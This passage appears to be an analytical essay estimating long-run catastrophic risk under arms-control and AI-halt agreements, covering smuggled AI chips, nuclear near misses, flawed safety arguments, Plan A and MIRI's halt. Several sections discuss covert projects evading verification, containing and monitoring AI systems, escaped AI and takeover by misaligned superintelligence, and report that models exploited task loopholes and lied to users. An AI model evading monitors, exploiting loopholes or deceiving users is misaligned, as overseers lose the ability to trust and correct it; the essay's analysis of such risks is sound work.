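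*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, attempts this sort of inference for an ongoing violation of American export controls, the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. Indictments and news reports up to the end of 2025 describe diverted or missing chips with the computing power of about 282,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved the equivalent of 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total computing power.

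Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. On the export side, it added up the known cases, discounted them because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, and scaled the total up to account for unreported cases. This gave a median of 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely number of chips each sold, and added an allowance for buyers who did not use the open grey market. This gave 700,000.

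The two estimates roughly agree, which is encouraging, but less so than if they were independent. They draw on some of the same smuggling cases, and both depend heavily on what journalists could find. The export estimate also depends on the share of smuggling that is discovered, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI chose a median of 25%, influenced by figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its range is 10 to 80%, though a note in the same report gives the top as 60%. Epoch AI concedes that the evidence cannot settle which end of the range is right.

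Even a correct figure of 25% would be too optimistic for a treaty in two respects. It includes shipments that investigators discovered long afterwards, when one arrest led them to a smuggler's earlier deals. Epoch AI notes that discovering past shipments is easier than intercepting them, but a treaty violation discovered after breakout still counts as a miss. Chip sellers must also make themselves known to customers, which a secret government project need not do.

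### Near misses and the risk of nuclear war

Before July 2000, no passenger had died in a Concorde crash. Then a tyre burst on take-off, the debris ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire and the aircraft crashed. The Concorde had made so few flights that this one accident turned it, statistically, from the safest airliner into the most dangerous. But as Hellman explains in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, earlier tyre failures had already shown the danger. Concorde tyres had failed ten to a hundred times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. Engineers could have estimated the chances of the remaining steps, a fire and then a crash, from fires and crashes of other aircraft.

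A verification regime with several layers could record violations that got past some layers before another caught them. Such cases are more common than catastrophes and show which layers fail together. If they became rarer while the rate of attempts and the quality of reporting stayed the same, that would be evidence of real improvement, which a record with few incidents cannot provide on its own.

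But near misses are hard to interpret. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (2018) collects 60 historical incidents, including the one actual nuclear war, in 1945. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett decline to derive a probability from them because experts disagree about how close the incidents came to nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, an officer, Vasili Arkhipov, may have stopped a Soviet submarine captain from launching a nuclear torpedo. By other accounts, the submarine was never close to a launch. The evidence can also take decades to appear. Americans did not learn about the nuclear torpedoes until forty years after the crisis.

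Hellman nevertheless puts the risk of a major nuclear war at about 1% a year. He argues that it is probably below 10%, because deterrence had lasted 66 years without anyone using a nuclear weapon in war. He also argues that it is probably above 0.1%, because at that rate current policies would have to work for about a thousand years. One crisis as serious as the Cuban missile crisis in 66 years suggests about fifteen in a thousand years, and he thinks at least one of them would probably lead to nuclear war. The 1% figure is midway between 0.1% and 10% in orders of magnitude, and he takes it to cover anything from about 0.3% to 3%.

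The upper limit of 10% a year is well supported, since at that rate the chance of 66 years without nuclear war would be about one in a thousand. The lower limit depends on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was. President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. If such a crisis happens once every 66 years, his estimate gives a yearly risk of 0.5 to 0.8%. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100, which gives 0.015% a year, far below Hellman's lower limit. Lesser crises and accidents would add to either figure.

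In *An existential discussion* (Hellman and Cerf, 2021), Vinton Cerf agrees that the risk of a global nuclear exchange is unacceptable but prefers to argue without numbers. He says most people find numbers hard to follow and others can twist them. This is reasonable advice for persuading people to reduce a risk, but it cannot help us decide when the risk is small enough, since Cerf regards any risk above zero as unacceptable.

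Luisa Rodriguez, writing for Rethink Priorities in 2019, combined several kinds of evidence instead. She estimated a yearly risk of 1.1% for any nuclear war and 0.38% for one between the United States and Russia. The figure for any nuclear war draws on the historical record (one nuclear war in 74 years), two surveys of experts and a forecast by people with a strong record of prediction. The figure for the United States and Russia is the simple average of three estimates:

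- 0.9%, from a model of accidental war based on past false alarms
- 0.24%, from a survey of 50 national security experts
- 0.01%, from the forecasters.

The three estimates do not measure quite the same thing, because the model leaves out deliberate war and the forecasters looked only as far as 2021. Rodriguez calls her results "deceptively precise" and says that formal Bayesian updating would have been better than a simple average. A reader suggested averaging the logarithms instead, which would lower the result from 0.38% to about 0.13%.

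Over long periods, a single average hides the disagreement that matters most. If we treat each of the three estimates as a constant annual risk, the chance of a thousand years without a war between the two countries is practically zero at 0.9%, 9% at 0.24% and 90% at 0.01%. Giving the three estimates equal credence makes the overall chance 33%, but using their average of 0.38% as the constant annual risk would make it only 2%.

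Rodriguez also reports that officers repeatedly concluded an alarm was false because no other system had detected an attack. This may mean that the safeguards work well, or that the world has repeatedly depended on the last safeguard. To tell which, we would need to know how many independent checks remained each time, and governments keep much of that secret.

### When the safety argument is wrong

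Any calculation of a very small risk rests on an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose the reported chance is one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand if it is flawed. The true risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

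Flaws this common are realistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They distinguish mistakes in the underlying theory, in the model that applies it, and in the calculations. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15 because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. One safety argument for the Brookhaven particle collider took about thirty steps to conclude that the risk was below two in a billion a year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong.

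Physicists sometimes quote even smaller probabilities. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one physicist at a conference on global catastrophic risks spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. No human argument is reliable enough to justify acting on a number that small.

When the calculated risk is almost zero, correcting a flaw in the calculation will nearly always raise the estimate, because there is hardly any room below it. For moderate risks, a flaw could just as easily mean that the risk is lower than calculated. Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument may be wrong, but reply that even if there were a 90% chance of that, the one-in-a-billion estimate should still rise to about one in ten million.

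Suppose the safety case for a verification regime gives a hazard of 0.005% a year, but there is a 5% chance that it contains a serious mistake, such as treating layers as independent when they are not. If it does, the hazard is 0.5% a year. The risk in the first year is then

0.95 × 0.005% + 0.05 × 0.5% ≈ 0.03%,

six times the calculated figure, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the possible mistake. The chance of surviving a thousand years is 90%. Lowering the calculated hazard all the way to zero would raise this only to 95%, because the 5% chance of a mistake would remain. A 99% chance of surviving that long would require about 99% confidence in the argument itself, and few arguments about the behaviour of governments over a thousand years deserve that.

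The same doubt applies to each number in the safety case. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start from the premise that people can rarely be certain of a safety claim. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a regime misses fewer than one violation in a thousand, but cannot say how many it misses if that claim is wrong. In the worst case, it would then miss every violation, so the overall chance that it misses the next one could be as high as 1.1%, nearly all of it due to the expert's 1% doubt.

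A second argument can reduce the doubt if it does not share the weaknesses of the original. Ord and colleagues praise a study of whether the Large Hadron Collider could create dangerous black holes. The physicists argued that such black holes would decay, and that any that didn't would be unlikely to behave in the way needed to cause harm. They also argued that, even if both of those arguments fail, the survival of dense stars rules out fast-growing black holes. For a verification regime, separate teams could estimate the hazard from blind tests, near misses and an analysis of how a state would cheat, while a "red team" tried to show that the regime was unsafe.

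Ord and colleagues also recommend checking whether a risk estimate correctly predicts smaller and more common failures. If the safety case for 100 nuclear plants predicts about five false alarms a year and inspectors get twenty in the first year, they already know that something in the safety case is wrong.

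## Agreements that buy time, and other ways to bound the total risk

Nobody can vouch for a treaty's safety over a thousand years, but it is easier to assess over twenty. A bridging agreement only has to hold until something else permanently lowers the risk. It can therefore be worth signing even if the annual risk under it is constant and much too high for a permanent agreement.

### The price of twenty years

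If the risk is 0.5% a year, the chance of surviving twenty years is 0.995^20, or about 90%. Under the same regime, the chance of surviving a thousand years is less than 1%.

Whatever replaces the bridge has to be far safer. For a 90% chance of surviving a thousand years, the yearly hazards can total at most 0.105. The bridge uses 0.100, leaving 0.005 for the other 980 years, which allows about one chance in 190,000 a year. For an 80% chance, the limit after the bridge is about one in 8,000 a year, still forty times lower than the yearly hazard during the bridge.

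Whether the price is worth paying also depends on the alternative. Suppose two powers would otherwise race to build a dangerous technology, with a single chance of catastrophe when they finish. Under an agreement they finish later and more safely, but they have to survive the wait. At 0.5% a year, the delay improves their chances only if the danger at the end is below these figures:

| Danger if they race | After a 10-year wait | After 20 years | After 50 years |
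|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.4% | 0.5% | no figure is low enough |
| 25% | 21% | 17% | 4% |
| 50% | 47% | 45% | 36% |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that many experts put the chance of human extinction from artificial intelligence at around 10%. It also cites Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. Someone who believes the risk is 10% should want a twenty-year delay only if it removes almost all of that risk, but at 25%, removing about a third is enough.

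### Plan A

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a bridge of this kind in unusual detail. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo argues that superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) is probably only a few years away and that none of the default paths through it are safe. The group offers its proposal, Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction.

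In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate existing chips and move nearly all of them into data centres both sides can audit. AI then improves under a shared limit on its capabilities, which both countries raise at the same rate, until it reaches roughly the level of the best human experts in the mid-2030s. There they pause and use these systems to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend.

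The blogger Scott Alexander summarises the verification plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He wrote some of the scenario but gives only his own opinions in the post. He reports an estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in huge data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and the governments could trace most of the others through the manufacturers' customer records. The technology for monitoring the data centres would take another year or two to develop.

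The number of missing chips depends on what the 1.5% is a percentage of, and Alexander applies the estimate to all existing chips in one place and to China's in another. In the scenario, the world has computing power equal to about 200 million H100 chips at the start of 2029, and 1.5% of that would be 3 million. In its supplement on covert projects, the AI Futures Project estimates that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear evidence of a violation. When the group works through a case in which China cheats, it assumes the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, or 0.25% of the world total.

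Epoch AI's central estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. That is only about 0.3% of the 2029 total, so a 98.5% success rate is compatible with never finding any of them. But it is more than the scenario's whole covert project, which has the equivalent of 500,000. Many of the smuggled chips may have worn out by 2030, and the Chinese government may not control them all, but 500,000 is still not a cautious upper limit.

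### How long the hidden chips would take

According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project calculates that a covert project with the missing chips would need more than a decade to give its owner a decisive advantage. One reader of the group's announcement worked out from the scenario that the covert project would reach superintelligence in about 2044, and asked why it should take so long to do what would otherwise have taken about a year. The group replied that computing power is a key driver of progress. About half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents would have gone to AI research, so the covert project has roughly one two-hundredth as much computing power.

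These figures happen to fit a square-root rule, since the square root of 200 is about 14. As a rough guide, that rule implies that three times as many hidden chips would shorten the wait from 14 years to 8, and six times as many, or 3 million, would shorten it to less than 6. Either wait would be shorter than the ten years the scenario needs. The real effect could be larger or smaller, but the safe length of the agreement clearly depends on how many chips its inspectors have failed to find.

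Better algorithms would also help the hidden project. Plan A requires developers to publish their research, partly to reduce their incentive to invest in discoveries, since competitors could copy them at once. Progress would then come mainly from adding chips at monitored sites, which a covert project couldn't copy. Several readers doubted this would work. One imagined an understaffed American agency taking months to notice that an Indian company had left the important details out of a paper, by which time its rivals had adopted the technique. According to another reader, a member of the group accepted in a later interview that regulators would have to be mainly responsible for slowing algorithmic progress.

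The group expects inventions such as reliable lie detectors to make it very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. One of its authors puts the chance of such detectors at about two in three if AI stays at the level of top human experts. The group thinks inspectors would very likely find a project of this size even without lie detectors, but it is less sure of that.

The AI Futures Project gives a covert project less than a 10% chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win. If China were certain to try, and if its victory counted as an existential catastrophe, a 10% chance over ten years would be about 1% a year. If China were only 50% likely to try, the risk would be about 0.5% a year. A reader objected that China might cheat even with poor odds, because merely signing the deal would slow the United States. That is a good reason to expect more attempts, but it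 doesn't make any one attempt more likely to succeed.

The danger from hidden chips also rises over time, from close to zero at first to serious as the covert project nears its goal. Extending the agreement from ten years to fifteen could therefore add much more risk than the first ten years did.

### When to leave the bridge

Alexander gives this danger as one of several reasons to finish within a decade or two. Another is that agreements collapse. The START and New START treaties lasted a few decades between them, but by his count the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A third reason is that dangerous AI will need less and less hardware. Finally, a long delay leaves the world exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other threats that advanced AI might help to prevent. He writes on Astral Codex Ten that the danger from AI falls during the delay while the other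 dangers accumulate, until at some point the two are equal.

We can calculate that point for an example. Suppose that finishing now carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, that research reduces this danger by 10% a year, and that the agreement has a hazard of 0.5% a year. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the year's research adds more to the chance of a safe finish than the year's hazard takes away. If D is the remaining danger, this holds while

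0.10 × D/(1 − D) > 0.005.

The two sides are equal when D is just under 5%, after about 17 years. The overall chance of survival is then 88%, compared with 75% for finishing at once. With a hazard of 0.1% a year, the best wait is 32 years and the chance of survival is 96%.

If research reduces the danger by only 2% a year, however, the best wait at the higher hazard is 11 years, and it improves the chance of survival by less than one percentage point. The value of a bridging agreement therefore depends as much on what people accomplish while it lasts as on how well they verify it. Plan A would have a vast number of expert-level AI systems do the research. They would work inside guarded data centres, watched by other AI systems and by people, so that the plan would not depend on trusting them. Containment would have to work on systems as able as the best human hackers and manipulators. If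 it failed at that level, the group would pause at a lower level of ability, where the research would presumably go more slowly.

The plan also tries to make an early collapse of the agreement less dangerous. Each side would build new data centres where the other could destroy them, with Mongolia as one proposed location for American chips. The group calls this mutually assured compute destruction. It should discourage a country from leaving the deal and racing ahead with the chips it built while the deal was in force. But it would also put valuable military targets within the other side's easy reach during the kind of crisis that ends agreements, which would replace some of the risk of a race with a risk of war.

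### Handing over the keys

At the end of Plan A, perhaps around 2040, people are very certain that some AI systems are fully aligned and give them the final say over what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. Elected or party leaders keep control of ordinary policy. In his example, an AI system controls the nuclear missiles and refuses if someone tries to launch them for no reason during a coup.

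This would remove the need to hurry. The dangers of going slowly come mostly from people breaking agreements or using weapons, and the new custodian could prevent both. In the scenario, superintelligence follows soon after the handover, but Alexander says this is only for the sake of the story. If the AI systems needed until 2100 to be sure that the next step was safe, he thinks we should let them take that long. The bridge therefore has to last only until someone can build a trustworthy custodian, not until someone can build superintelligence safely.

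### A halt with no end date

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a halt instead. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training any AI model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor training runs above 10^22. Some well-known models already exceed the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times as many operations to train. The coalition would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The halt would last until developers could proceed safely, potentially for decades.

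How much time the halt gains would depend on which countries take part. By their estimate, if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

A fixed halt of fifty years at 0.5% a year would carry a 22% chance of catastrophe, and one of a hundred years 39%. At 0.1% a year, the figures are 5% and 10%. But an open-ended halt has no fixed length. Suppose researchers have a constant chance s each year of finding a safe way forward, and the hazard is h. As in the race between detection and breakout, the chance that catastrophe comes first is its share of the combined rate:

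h / (h + s).

With an annual hazard of 0.5%, the total risk is 13% if the average wait for a solution is thirty years, 33% if it is a hundred years, and 100% if no solution ever comes.

This formula also helps compare the halt with Plan A. A plan with a hazard of 1% a year and an average wait of ten years has a 9% chance of ending in catastrophe before it succeeds. A halt with a hazard of 0.2% a year and an average wait of forty years has a 7% chance. The total risk depends on the ratio of h to s, so a plan isn't automatically better because it is quicker or has a lower yearly hazard.

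MIRI's ban on research would probably lower both. It would slow any covert project that relies on published ideas, but researchers would also lose the help of more capable AI. Members of the AI Futures Project think it is probably impossible to solve alignment without making some algorithmic progress. If so, a ban strict enough to be safe might also delay the alignment solution that would allow it to end. They still consider a shutdown, which they call Plan S, a serious proposal that could turn out better than their own.

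One reader defended a long halt by arguing that the hazard would fall over time. He hoped that by 2126 the great powers might be as friendly as France and Germany are today, after a century of progress like Europe's since 1926. That century included the Second World War, so the example is better evidence that rivals can become friends than that the years before then would be safe.

Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but acknowledge that advances in AI could weaken it. The agreement's hazard is therefore more likely to rise than to stay constant, unless the ban on research holds.

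### More time to react

Both plans rely heavily on finding hidden chips, but a longer breakout time would make the search less urgent. One commenter on Plan A proposed that the powers destroy a large share of their AI chips, the factories that make them, and the machines that print the finest circuits. The commenter guessed that the industry would then need 10 to 20 years to recover if the deal failed. China's experience gives this guess some support. Another reader said China had been trying to build its own version of the most advanced printing machine since roughly 2019. Reuters reported a prototype in 2025 and a government target of working chips by 2028. This timeline suggests that even a major power with access to experienced engineers needs about a decade.

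A longer breakout time is especially valuable when an agreement collapses. Suppose the parties need five years on average to negotiate a replacement, with the same chance of success each year. If dangerous AI is one year away when the agreement collapses, the probability that they will be too late is e^(−1/5), or 82%. If it is fifteen years away, the probability is e^(−3), or 5%. Suppose also that the agreement has a 2% chance of collapsing each year and that a race has a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe. Lengthening the breakout time from one year to fifteen then cuts the annual risk of a collapse leading to catastrophe from 0.4% to 0.025%, without any improvement in detection.

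The cost would be very high, since ordinary computers depend on many of the same factories. Kokotajlo's group also worries that 100,000 hidden chips might give little advantage in Plan A's world but a large one in a world that had given up advanced AI. The commenter replied that such chips probably break after about five years of use, and that a covert project could no longer replace them. He also thought that turning a clever AI into military power would require factories and robots that everyone would notice, at least if the world had few of either.

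Plan A, by contrast, adds enormous numbers of chips at monitored sites, so its breakout time after a collapse could be very short. It relies on the threat of destroying those chips to make up for this.

### Recovery and dispersal

A failure is an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent. If humanity could recover from nine out of ten failures that would otherwise be permanent, the hazard would fall tenfold, just as it would if inspectors cut both misses and dangerous false alarms tenfold. Stores of seeds and technical knowledge, or factories that can work without global trade, might help humanity recover from a war or a pandemic.

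Recovery helps more with some dangers than others. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive the wars, cyberattacks and biological attacks that AI might make worse. They expect no second chance with a misaligned superintelligence, which could permanently disempower or kill everyone. Recovery plans for AI therefore have to take effect while an escaped system is still weak. Plan A includes one such measure, an offer to trade with escaped AI systems instead of treating them purely as enemies.

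Recovery also can't make the total hazard finite if the chance of recovering is the same after every failure. If that chance is 90%, humanity has only about a 35% chance of recovering from ten failures in a row. Survivors who rebuilt the same technologies and rivalries would return to the time of perils.

Dispersal works by ensuring that no single failure reaches everyone. Suppose humanity lives in one self-sufficient settlement with a 0.1% chance of destruction each year. If there is a second settlement, equally vulnerable but independent, and the survivors of either can rebuild the other in fifty years on average, humanity dies out only if the remaining settlement fails before the other is rebuilt. The extinction risk then drops to about 0.009% a year. A third settlement lowers it to about 0.001%.

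Settlements, like layers of verification, can fail together. If one disaster in twenty strikes every settlement at once, those shared disasters alone add 0.005% a year to the total risk, however many settlements there are. Distance may protect people from pandemics as well as natural disasters, but it offers much less protection from a hostile superintelligence that can travel or send instructions wherever people can. Each new settlement would also need its own inspectors, since it could become a convenient place to hide a violation.

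### Institutions that do not drift

Every option so far requires people to maintain the safeguards for as long as the danger lasts. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the intellectual work humans do, could make institutions stable for far longer. Human institutions change because their members die, their successors want different things, and people reinterpret the rules or overthrow them. A digital institution could avoid much of this. It could store many copies of a detailed record of its goals and use error correction to repair any copy that changed. AI systems could carry out those goals, and the institution could compare them with stored originals and replace any that had drifted. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution that also had enough economic and military power to defeat challengers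 could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They do not argue that this would be desirable.

Keeping several copies of the rules makes losing them much less likely. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of corruption in a year, and once a year the institution restores every copy to the majority version. With a single copy, corruption is almost certain within a thousand years. With five copies, a majority is corrupted in the same year about once in 100,000 years. With eleven, this happens about once in two billion years, so the chance of losing the rules within a million years is about 0.04%.

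An institution like this could solve the problem that makes ordinary treaties fail. Its inspectors would not retire or lose interest, and if it could stop anyone from inventing new ways to cheat, it would not have to keep improving forever. In principle, it would supply the mechanism Thorstad asks for.

But error correction preserves whatever the original contains, including its mistakes. If the AI systems pursue the wrong goal in some rare situation, every copy shares the flaw, and comparing the copies will not reveal it. The calculation also assumes that the copies fail independently, but an attacker who can alter one may be able to alter them all.

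### Trusting the new custodian

Handing power to such an institution replaces many small yearly risks with one large risk at the handover. If the institution has a 5% chance of a fatal flaw, the handover is about as dangerous as ten more years under an agreement with a hazard of 0.5% a year. The exchange could still be excellent if a sound institution adds almost no hazard of its own, because the 5% risk is taken only once. But nobody can yet measure the chance of a flaw well, and the exchange would be terrible if that chance were actually 50%.

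Plan A requires near-certainty that the custodian is aligned. In 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing training methods did not produce AI systems that people could trust with the power to disempower humanity. Users could fairly easily word requests to get around a model's restrictions, and models exploited loopholes in their tasks and lied to users despite their developers' best efforts. Nobody could be certain why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in situations unlike its training.

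A custodian would probably be harder to check than those models. It would have to be capable enough to control nuclear weapons and resist every attempt to take them back, and Scher and colleagues think that far tougher alignment problems are likely to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. Plan A allows more than a decade for better methods, but these would have to show that a system is trustworthy when it has the power to do harm. Good behaviour by a system without that power is only weak evidence of this.

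If a custodian's founders gave it cruel or short-sighted rules, it could also work perfectly and make those rules permanent. Locking in a tyranny would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, so a regime that ended the risk of extinction this way would not have ended the time of perils safely.

Plan A reduces this danger by giving the AI systems control of a few critical powers while people continue to make policy. Narrow rules leave less room for a permanent moral mistake, although whoever controls the weapons may find it easy to control everything else. The founders could also let later generations amend the rules, but this brings back some of the risk the institution was meant to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the original rules contain a disastrous mistake. Suppose also that an amendment procedure would certainly correct it in time, but would carry a 0.01% chance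 each year of a disastrous amendment. Allowing amendments would then be safer over periods of up to about a thousand years, and fixed rules would be safer over longer periods.
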